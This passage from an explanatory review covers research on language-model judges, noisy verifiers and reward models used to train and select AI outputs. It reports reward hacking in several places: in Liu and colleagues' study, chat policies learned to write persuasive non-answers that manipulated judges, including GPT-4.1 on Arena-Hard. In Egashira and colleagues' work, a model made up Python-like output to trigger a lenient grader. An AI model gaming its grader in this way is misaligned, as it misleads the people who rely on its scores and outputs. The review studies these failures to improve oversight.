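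General vision-language models, which read both images and text, gave smaller but more even gains as selectors, between 6% and 14% on every metric. Gains across all the metrics are better evidence of real improvement than a large gain on one, although the translation results show that several metrics can agree and still be wrong. These comparisons did not include human ratings.

Scores from these general models were also too coarse to identify the best draft, so choosing by score alone was close to random. When the models scored drafts from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for the top score, and in roughly 30% at least twenty drafts shared it. Rawal and colleagues therefore used the scores to discard the weaker half of the drafts and give each of the others a starting rating. The model then compared the remaining drafts in pairs, the ratings were adjusted based on the results,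 and the draft with the highest final rating was selected. Images chosen this way did better on all three metrics than those chosen by score alone.

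## Chat models trained by one language-model judge and graded by others

Most requests to a chat model have no reference answer or exact check, so developers often use one language-model judge to score outputs during training and another to measure the result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a team at Meta and Yale tested how far the second judge can be trusted.

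They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a language model in place of the gold reward model. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, which were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b graded the trained chat models on 1,000 new prompts. It wasn't a fully independent evaluator, because the judges had learned from its scores.

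Some of the judges were direct and gave a score at once, while the others wrote out their reasoning first. These reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its scores.

### Only the reasoning judges raised both grades

With direct judges, most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their grade from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, that grade peaked higher and fell later, but every policy was badly overoptimized by the end, and a KL penalty didn't prevent this.

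With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training score also approached the maximum, but this time gpt-oss-120b's grade kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone looking only at these two scores would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 outputs from the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The model had learned to write text that consistently manipulated a judge into giving a high score without answering the request. The sudden acceleration late in training probably marks the point where the policies learned to do this. The judges' instructions already included rules against manipulation, because preliminary runs had produced similar outputs. Even with more specific rules, gpt-oss-120b didn't detect the manipulation.

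The effect carried over to a judge that had no part in the training. On the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), and 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, while OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4% and 86.8%. The benchmark's prompts differed from those used in training, and for the first policy the grading format did too. The effect did not carry over from every policy, as those built on the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

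Liu and colleagues did not test selection, but their results suggest that having GPT-4.1 choose among this Llama model's samples would do little good if nearly all of them fail to answer. The results also suggest that if GPT-4.1 chose among answers from several models, it would often pick the Llama model's persuasive non-answer over a real answer.

### Agreement with the labelling judge didn't predict the outcome

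Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The rubrics in the table are lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request.

| Training judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's grade of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
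| 8 billion, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14 billion, direct | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning at medium length | 86.0 | Varied by policy |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning briefly | 79.9 | Fell |

The direct judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but its policies' outside grades fell. Of two judges with agreement near 86, one trained policies whose outside grades kept rising, while the other's policies got falling grades. The judges whose policies kept improving had both learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's full-length reasoning, which averaged about 980 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter judge, compared with 43 for the brief version. Judge size also mattered, since policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge declined too, though less than those trained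 with the direct judge of the same size.

A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges share errors with gpt-oss-120b. A judge that imitates another's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, including some that ordinary answers rarely expose, and a policy that exploits those weaknesses gets high grades from both. Direct judges would share fewer errors with gpt-oss-120b, so a policy that exploits them gets lower grades from it. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much the judges' errors overlapped, and they describe the reasoning judges as more effective for the narrower goal of a high grade from gpt-oss-120b. For a developer who wants useful answers, the falling grade was more helpful because it was a sign that the policy was exploiting its judge.

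*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports the opposite ranking in creative writing. Its reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but direct judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the peak was 961 for the direct judge and 803 for the reasoning judge. However, the gold evaluator gave verdicts without reasoning, so the reasoning judges had no reasoning to imitate. In both studies, the judges that graded the same way as the evaluator generally produced the policies it rated highest. This fits the shared-error explanation, although the studies differ in many other ways and a small follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive.

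The form of the score can also matter more than its accuracy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific questions. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings but trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, and the training algorithm learns only from differences in score between answers to the same prompt. Many of the improvements were small compared with the variation between runs.

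Large differences in agreement can still be informative. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies at Scale AI with judges that checked answers against written criteria. Their reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92%.

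Among the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. It stayed between 15% and 21% when gpt-oss-120b was the training judge. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b improved until the end.

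### What agreement percentages leave out

Two judges can agree often just because most answers get the same verdict. If each passes 90% of answers at random, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With 94% observed agreement, these two judges would have a kappa of 0.67.

In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of multi-part instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b judged the same responses from 14 models. Each pair of judges agreed on 93 to 95% of the items that needed a judge, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64. The judges still ranked the 14 models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, four judges ranked models with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1.

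Agreement on rankings is weak evidence of how well a scorer will select answers at deployment, because a ranking averages over many prompts, while a selection scorer compares answers to one prompt, often from one model. Afrin and Shihab describe a 2026 audit by Eddie Landesberg in which a judge's overall correlation with quality labels made it look much better at picking the best of four answers than it was. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts.

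Chance-corrected measures have problems too. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges whether requests and responses were safe. When they translated responses to requests for advice, such as financial advice, the judge Command A gave matching verdicts across six languages 98.7% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09 on its 0-to-1 scale, because Command A gave nearly all the responses the same verdict. The researchers therefore recommend looking at both numbers.

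The judges also differed in what they counted as safe. Gemma rated 13% of the English requests for advice safe, and Llama rated 81% safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Judges that apply different standards can disagree even when neither has misread the answer.

Judges from different developers often disagree more than judges from the same developer. *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026) used three judges to grade Claude Haiku 4.5's diagnoses of network faults. Two Gemini judges agreed with each other on 98% of the diagnoses and rated about 94% of them correct. GPT-5.5 agreed with each Gemini judge on 86% and rated 82% correct. A developer who checked one Gemini judge only against the other would have missed this gap.

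Judges from the same company don't always agree either. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four OpenAI models tried to identify the step where an agent went wrong. The two from the GPT-6 generation agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or o3. The paper concludes that the four judges represented only two lineages with different biases. Part of the gap was noise, since GPT-5.5 and o3 often changed their answers when asked again.

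*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that when human raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label can make the judge appear to match or surpass them. High agreement among judges also doesn't show that they are right. The judges in *Lumen-bench* (2026), which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were unanimous on 91% of cases, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out correlated errors.

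### Different models often make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure shared mistakes directly by using questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with another measure, and found that judges favour models similar to themselves.

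Kim and colleagues then graded models against the answers of another model, the judge. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Models weaker than the judge therefore looked more accurate than they were, especially if they came from the same company as the judge.

Voting doesn't remove mistakes that most voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

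Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from different companies.

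This test treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and many of its questions were disputed. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority views. But Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 effective votes, on a preference task with fixed correct answers. Human annotators shared fewer mistakes, with ten of them worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

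*Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses the same formula as Kohli to calculate that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only as much as 1.1 independent ones would. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that average correlations also understated the risk of every model failing at once, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended mathematics, programming and science questions.

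For two judges, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to separate accuracy from independence. If both rates are 20%, two independent judges accept 4% of false claims together. With a correlation of 0.36 the figure is 9.8%, and with 0.26 it is 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each judge's error rate to 15% brings it down further, to 6.8%.

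These correlations are realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, partly with simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore a weak safeguard, and a more accurate judge may help more.

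### What would count as an independent judge

A second judge is useful to the extent that it rejects bad answers the first accepted. In the earlier example of patch checkers, adding a second checker whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's raised accuracy from 69% to 95%, while adding one with the same mistakes did not raise it.

To measure how often a judge rejects such answers, one needs outputs from the trained policy and a trustworthy way to tell which are good. Rates measured on ordinary answers can be misleading, as Liu and colleagues' agreement figures were. Disagreement between judges alone doesn't establish that they are independent, since Google's reward models disagreed when only their random seeds differed and still shared faults. A judge that labelled the training judge's data is a poor candidate. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 had not labelled that data, but it still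 failed on the trained outputs.

Afrin and Shihab recommend checks that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier combined with a held-out judge. They show that a single imperfect reference can distort the measurement of shared error. If the reference underrates an answer, every judge that scores the answer correctly seems to overrate it, so they all appear to make the same mistake. Two references with unrelated errors remove the distortion. The errors of two language models may be related, and their scores may not even agree. In Afrin and Shihab's test, two held-out judges from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

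Changing what judges are asked can reveal more than changing the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel used the same written criteria as the training judge, so it couldn't penalize anything the criteria left out. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that on 78.4% of prompts, judges comparing answers without the criteria preferred the original model to the one trained with gpt-oss-120b. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

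A logical check can find some of the errors two judges share without needing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues showed models a claim and its opposite separately. If two models accept both, they must share at least one error. For models' ordinary outputs on three datasets, the check proved that when two models accepted the same claim, both were wrong in at least 2 to 11% of cases. The true figure was 8 to 37%. The check misses errors in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

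Reading the outputs was enough to expose the failure in Liu and colleagues' study. Automated auditing may help when there are too many outputs to read. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent flagged all six training runs in which the policy had exploited the judge, without having access to the judge itself.

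## The same faulty grader used for training and for selection in mathematics

In mathematics, a researcher can start with an exact grader instead of a language-model judge and add a known amount of error to it. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, did this and used the same faulty grader both to train a model and to select its outputs.

The model was OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The exact grader compares a response's final answer with the known one. Hou made two faulty versions of it. One reverses each verdict with probability ε, so with ε = 0.1 it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The other checks only whether the response has the required tags around its answer.

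For selection, the original model wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 problems, and each grader picked one solution per problem. For training, each grader supplied the reward for 80 steps, usually in two runs with different random seeds. Hou measured every trained model with the exact grader. An early version of the evaluation had reused the training reward, which made models rewarded for format appear nearly 100% accurate.

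### Selection lost a larger share of its gain

| Grader | Selection: accuracy | Selection: gain kept | Training: accuracy | Training: gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.9% | – | 18.3% | – |
| Exact | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1%, 45.9% | 91%, 106% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% | 14% | other problems used | 61%, 83% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% | 0% | not reported | – |
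| Format only | 21.3% | 1% | 26.0%, 22.5% | 30%, 16% |

The gain kept is the improvement with the faulty grader divided by the improvement with the exact grader. For selection with 10% flips, it is (0.531 − 0.209)/(0.772 − 0.209) = 0.322/0.563, or 57%.

These shares have different denominators. Selection with the 10% grader gained 32 percentage points, more than the 26 that training gained with the exact grader, though selection needed 32 samples per problem. The results therefore show only that noise takes away a smaller share of the possible gain in training than in selection, not that a noisy grader is more useful in training. A majority vote, which needs no grader, reached 45.5%, less than selection with the 10% grader but far more than selection with the 30% grader.

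### Wrong answers outnumber right ones on hard problems

If a pass/fail grader accepts several samples, best-of-n has to choose among them at random. Suppose 16 of the 32 samples are right. If the grader flips 10% of its verdicts, it accepts 14.4 right samples and 1.6 wrong ones on average, so the pick is right about 90% of the time.

If only one sample is right, the grader probably accepts it, but it also accepts 3.1 of the 31 wrong ones on average. The pick is then right with probability

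0.9 × (1 − 0.9³²)/(32 × 0.1) ≈ 27%.

Drawing more samples wouldn't help, since by the ROC formula given earlier, accuracy on a problem the model solves one time in 32 approaches 22% as the number of samples grows. The number of wrong answers is enough to explain the loss. Hou's explanation is that the best candidates are easy to confuse because their true scores are nearly equal, but the answers here are simply right or wrong.

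Nearly all the damage on such a problem comes from false positives (wrong answers the grader accepts). A grader that rejects 10% of right answers but never accepts a wrong one would pick the single right sample 90% of the time, while one that accepts 10% of wrong answers but never rejects a right one would pick it only 30% of the time.

Real graders differ in this respect. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the language model's errors were random, it would pick the single right sample 8% of the time. Hou's symmetric flips therefore harm selection more than the rule-based checker's errors would, but less than the language model's would.

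Selection also loses accuracy because best-of-n relies on the verdict on a single sample. Suppose four samples give the right answer, eight share one wrong answer and the other twenty each give a different wrong answer. A majority vote returns the shared wrong answer, and best-of-n with 10% of verdicts flipped is right 59% of the time. A better rule adds one point to an answer for each acceptance, subtracts one for each rejection and returns the answer with the most points. It is right about 95% of the time if the grader's errors on different samples are independent.

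### Group normalization doesn't cancel the noise

Hou trained with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem, here eight, and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Let η be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With flips, the expected reward is

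(1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = (1 − 2ε)η + ε.

With ε = 0.1, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The flips shrink the difference between right and wrong by the factor 1 − 2ε, here 0.8, and then add ε to every reward. Subtracting the group average removes the added ε. Hou argues that dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 0.8 "exactly", leaving only some extra randomness.

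That would be true if every right answer received 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.1, but each verdict is still 0 or 1. Suppose two of the eight answers are right. With exact grading, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantages are +1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. If the grader also accepts one wrong answer, all three accepted answers get an advantage of +1.29. The standard deviation rises to 0.48, whereas Hou's argument depends on it falling by a fifth.

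El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derived the average effect. Noise multiplies GRPO's expected gradient, which sets the direction and size of an update, by

(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · σ/σ̃,

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers accepted, ρ⁻ is the share of right answers rejected, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and noisy rewards. For 10% flips, this factor is 0.72 at Hou's starting accuracy of 18% and 0.80 at 44%. Normalization therefore cancels none of the shrinkage, and early in training it adds to it.

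El Mansouri and colleagues tested a correction that replaces each reward r with (r − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the false positive and false negative rates. The corrected reward's expected value is the true reward, but the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalization undoes it. On GSM8K, with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives (right answers rejected), a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 75.7% without the correction and 75.4% with it. When they also divided by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, it reached 77.9%, close to the 78.4% from exact grading.

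In Hou's runs, the optimizer, Adam, has to make up for the smaller gradient. Adam divides each parameter's recent average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient, so if every gradient shrinks by the same factor, its steps stay the same size. Hou mentions this as an additional safeguard, but it is the main correction for the smaller gradient. The correction is imperfect because the factor varies between problems and the flips add randomness that raises the squared gradients. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, likewise warn that one can't infer the size of an Adam update from the shrinkage of the expected gradient.

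The remaining randomness does little harm in training because its effects average out. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the 10% grader still accepts at least one of them 57% of the time. A single accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65, as if it were right. Selection would give that wrong answer to a user, but in training it has only a small effect among 2,560 groups of answers, and the effects of random flips have no common direction.

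### How far Hou's training results can be trusted

Hou trained with the exact grader only once, and the two runs with 10% flips differ by 3.8 points, about 15% of the attainable gain, so a real loss of 10% of that gain could easily go unnoticed.

The 30% condition is harder to interpret. An infrastructure failure interrupted its test, so Hou compared the models after 60 steps on 1,024 other problems, apparently with greedy decoding. Accuracy started at 42.3% and rose to 51.7% with the exact grader. It rose to 48.1% and 50.1% in the two runs with 30% flips. The one usable run with 10% flips kept 99% of the gain. Hou had predicted that the added randomness would cause a disproportionate loss at 30%. But the factor derived by El Mansouri and colleagues is only 0.3 to 0.4 at that noise level, so the same loss could occur if Adam only partly restored the gradient.

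Some of the gains in the main results could come from training making the model less random, rather than teaching it to solve new problems. Before training, the model solved 42.3% of problems with greedy decoding but only 21.4% when sampling, so reducing randomness alone could nearly double the accuracy of single samples. This may explain part of the gain from the format check. In the original model, 94% of responses already had the right format, and only 19.4% of those were correct. Training on format still raised accuracy to 22.5% and 26.0%.

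Training with 50% flips would show how much accuracy rises when the reward carries no information, but Hou doesn't report such a run. Another study, described in *Checking the Checkers*, found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse in that study, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

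### Whether random errors only slow training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a theoretical argument for Hou's optimistic result. They describe a grader by J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. Flips of 10%, 30% and 50% give J = 0.8, 0.4 and 0. If p is the model's chance of a wrong answer, GRPO changes it at the rate

dp/dt = −c · (J/σ̃) · p²(1 − p)²,

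where c is a constant set by the learning rate. Whenever J is positive, p eventually falls to zero, so noise affects the speed of learning but not where it ends. With J = 0 nothing is learned, and with a negative J the model gets worse. Experiments with programming problems showed the same change of direction at J = 0. The last errors are slow to disappear if the grader rejects some right answers, because p then shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t².

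Some experiments come close to this prediction. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of problems, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with exact rewards. Training failed with 50% flips. Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant of noise, collapsing at 30% according to *Checking the Checkers*. In programming, Plesner and colleagues found losses of under one point at noise rates up to 20% and about two points at 30%, though their confidence intervals include larger losses.

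Both of these studies flipped all the rewards for a problem together, which reverses every advantage in the group but still gives right and wrong answers different rewards. Lv and colleagues expected flips of individual answers, the kind Hou used, to matter even less. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite in a small comparison with 10% noise. Flipping whole groups left the final score at 0.883, compared with 0.884 for exact rewards, while flipping individual answers lowered it to 0.863.

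Other results contradict the idea that noise only slows training. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K with 5% false positives and 15% false negatives, which gives the same J as Hou's 10% flips. Accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 65.7% with exact rewards. They proved that with a KL penalty, which their training included, noise lowers final accuracy however long training lasts. Noise shrinks the reward but not the penalty, so it acts like a larger β. Part of the loss may come from changing GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update, since restoring it raised accuracy with noisy rewards by about six points in a short test. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* also reports results for small models trained on GSM8K, where the accuracy gap persisted with many more samples per problem.

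### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Hou's format check makes a different kind of error from the flips. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on anything else about the problem or the output. A systematic error depends on some other feature of them, such as a keyword, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. Hou's flips depend on a scrambled code computed from the response's text, so the same text always gets the same verdict, but there is no pattern a model could learn.

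Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. With exact grading, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random grading errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", OLMo3-7B's accuracy stalled at 64%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. The effect depended on how common the word was at the start of training and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average.

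The grader's initial error rate poorly predicted how much damage it did. Accuracy stalled when the grader accepted answers slightly above or below the true value. Accepting close answers on only one side allows strictly fewer errors, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo3.

The asymmetry in Hou's results can reverse when the grader's errors are rare and systematic. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and 1% of its wrong answers contain a phrase that the grader always accepts. Using this grader to pick from 32 samples of the original model gives a right answer about 96% of the time, compared with 69% when 10% of the grader's verdicts are flipped at random. Training with this grader can spread the phrase to every output. The grader then accepts every output and can't rank them, and a different scorer used for selection can find only the right answers that remain.

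Using the exact grader in one step out of ten reduced the stalls to delays, but preventing collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the models still produced the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Language-model graders make systematic errors even when no one adds them deliberately. Plesner and colleagues had graders predict whether programs would pass their tests, and trained on those predictions. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the best true score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 from running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it was 0.704, and the grader's scores kept rising while the true score fell. Both graders accepted over 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller one accepted were wrong. Each result comes from a single run.

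Errors in the reference answers are systematic too, because a wrong reference answer makes the grader reject the right answer every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the labels were right in a dataset that earlier work had used as an example of entirely wrong labels. After they removed those, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining wrong labels was 9 points less accurate on MATH-500 than when trained on correct ones. Its accuracy was about the same as when training rewarded any response that put its answer in a box. The wrong labels were a Qwen model's mistakes, so the policy could earn rewards by repeating errors it already tended to make. Corrections designed for random noise didn't help.

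Wrong labels also reduced what selection could achieve afterwards. The trained model did better than the original on single attempts, but with several attempts its pass@k was up to 6.1 points lower.

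## Reward models that select well can train badly

In Hou's experiments, randomly flipping verdicts removed more of the possible gain in selection than in training. Learned scorers can instead work well for selection and badly for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers for coding agents that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts. As rewards for reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

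### Two verifiers with the same selection result

Shum and colleagues trained verifiers to score a coding agent's work without running tests. Each verifier takes in a whole attempt, including the agent's commands, the tool outputs and the final patch, and outputs YES or NO for whether the attempt solved the problem. The score is the probability of YES. To make training examples, the team had agents attempt real software problems and labelled each attempt by whether its patch passed the tests.

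Verifiers A and B were each trained on 20,000 attempts. A's attempts came from several agents and several problem collections, with two successes for every failure. B's came from Claude Sonnet 4 and a single collection, with four failures for every success. Using A to select among attempts on SWE-bench Verified raised the share of problems solved by 4.7 percentage points, and using B raised it by 4.5.

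Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, while reinforcement learning uses every score. Shum and colleagues therefore measured two other properties. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, and it equals the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from true probabilities of success. It sorts attempts into bins by score, here ten, and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the number of attempts:

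ECE = Σ (share of attempts in bin) × |success rate in bin − average score in bin|.

If attempts that score about 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the gap for that bin is 0.3.

Suppose two scorers, X and Y, rate four patches for one bug. The table gives their scores and the advantages that GRPO would compute from them.

| Patch | X's score | Advantage under X | Y's score | Advantage under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
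| 1, right | 0.95 | +1.13 | 0.95 | +0.93 |
| 2, right | 0.85 | +0.85 | 0.25 | −1.67 |
| 3, wrong | 0.25 | −0.85 | 0.85 | +0.56 |
| 4, wrong | 0.15 | −1.13 | 0.75 | +0.19 |

Both scorers pick patch 1. X has an AUC of 1 and Y has an AUC of 0.5, because Y puts patch 2 below both wrong patches. Each patch is alone in its bin, so the calibration error is the average gap between score and outcome, which is 0.15 for X and 0.60 for Y. Training on Y's scores would make both wrong patches more likely and, as its strongest effect, make patch 2 less likely even though it is right.

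The real verifiers differed in the same direction. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and A's calibration error was about a third of B's. Dorner and colleagues' theorem helps explain how the two could still select equally well. With many samples, best-of-n depends mainly on the end of the ROC curve where the thresholds are strictest, while AUC depends on the whole curve.

In a larger experiment, calibration also varied widely while selection barely changed. Shum and colleagues trained verifiers with different ratios of successes to failures and used them to pick from 32 attempts by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max. The success rate stayed between 69.4% and 71.8%, while the calibration error ranged from 0.12 to 0.54. The verifier that selected best had a calibration error of 0.30.

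### What caused the collapse is uncertain

A calibrated scorer doesn't always give the same expected policy update as true correctness, contrary to the argument in the paper's appendix. If a policy succeeds 20% of the time, a scorer that gives every attempt 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, but training on its scores teaches the policy nothing because all the rewards are equal. Conversely, halving all of a good scorer's scores would ruin its calibration without changing GRPO's advantages, which don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

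The AUC figure has a different weakness, because it pools attempts at all 500 problems. A scorer could rank the patches for each bug perfectly, but score every patch for one bug above 0.8 and every patch for another below 0.2. If half the patches for each bug are right, its pooled AUC is only 0.75, since wrong patches for the first bug outscore right ones for the second. Selection would still be perfect, and the difference in scores between bugs wouldn't affect training, because GSPO, the algorithm Shum and colleagues used, compares attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does.

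B's collapse therefore shows that good selection doesn't guarantee good training, but it doesn't show which of B's defects was responsible. The verifiers also differed in three aspects of their training data. B's scores for eight randomly chosen problems suggest that poor ranking was part of the problem, since many successful attempts scored low and many failed ones scored high.

### One model that did both jobs

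The final model, SWE-RM, learned from about 100,000 attempts. When it picked from 32 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, it raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. Some of this gain came from reading very long attempts. In a test of different length limits, a verifier that could read 32,000 tokens scored only 12.5% of the attempts, and the success rate with Qwen3-Coder-Max was 67.4%, compared with 74.4% at 256,000 tokens.

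For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score with the test result:

- tests passed: 1 + score
- attempt unfinished: −0.5 + score
- otherwise: score

Because the score is between 0 and 1, an attempt that fails the tests cannot receive a higher reward than one that passes. SWE-RM's mistakes can only affect the order among passing attempts or among failing ones. The resulting policy solved 54.8% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for a policy trained on test results alone. Training on SWE-RM's score alone improved the policy faster at first but led to a weaker final result.

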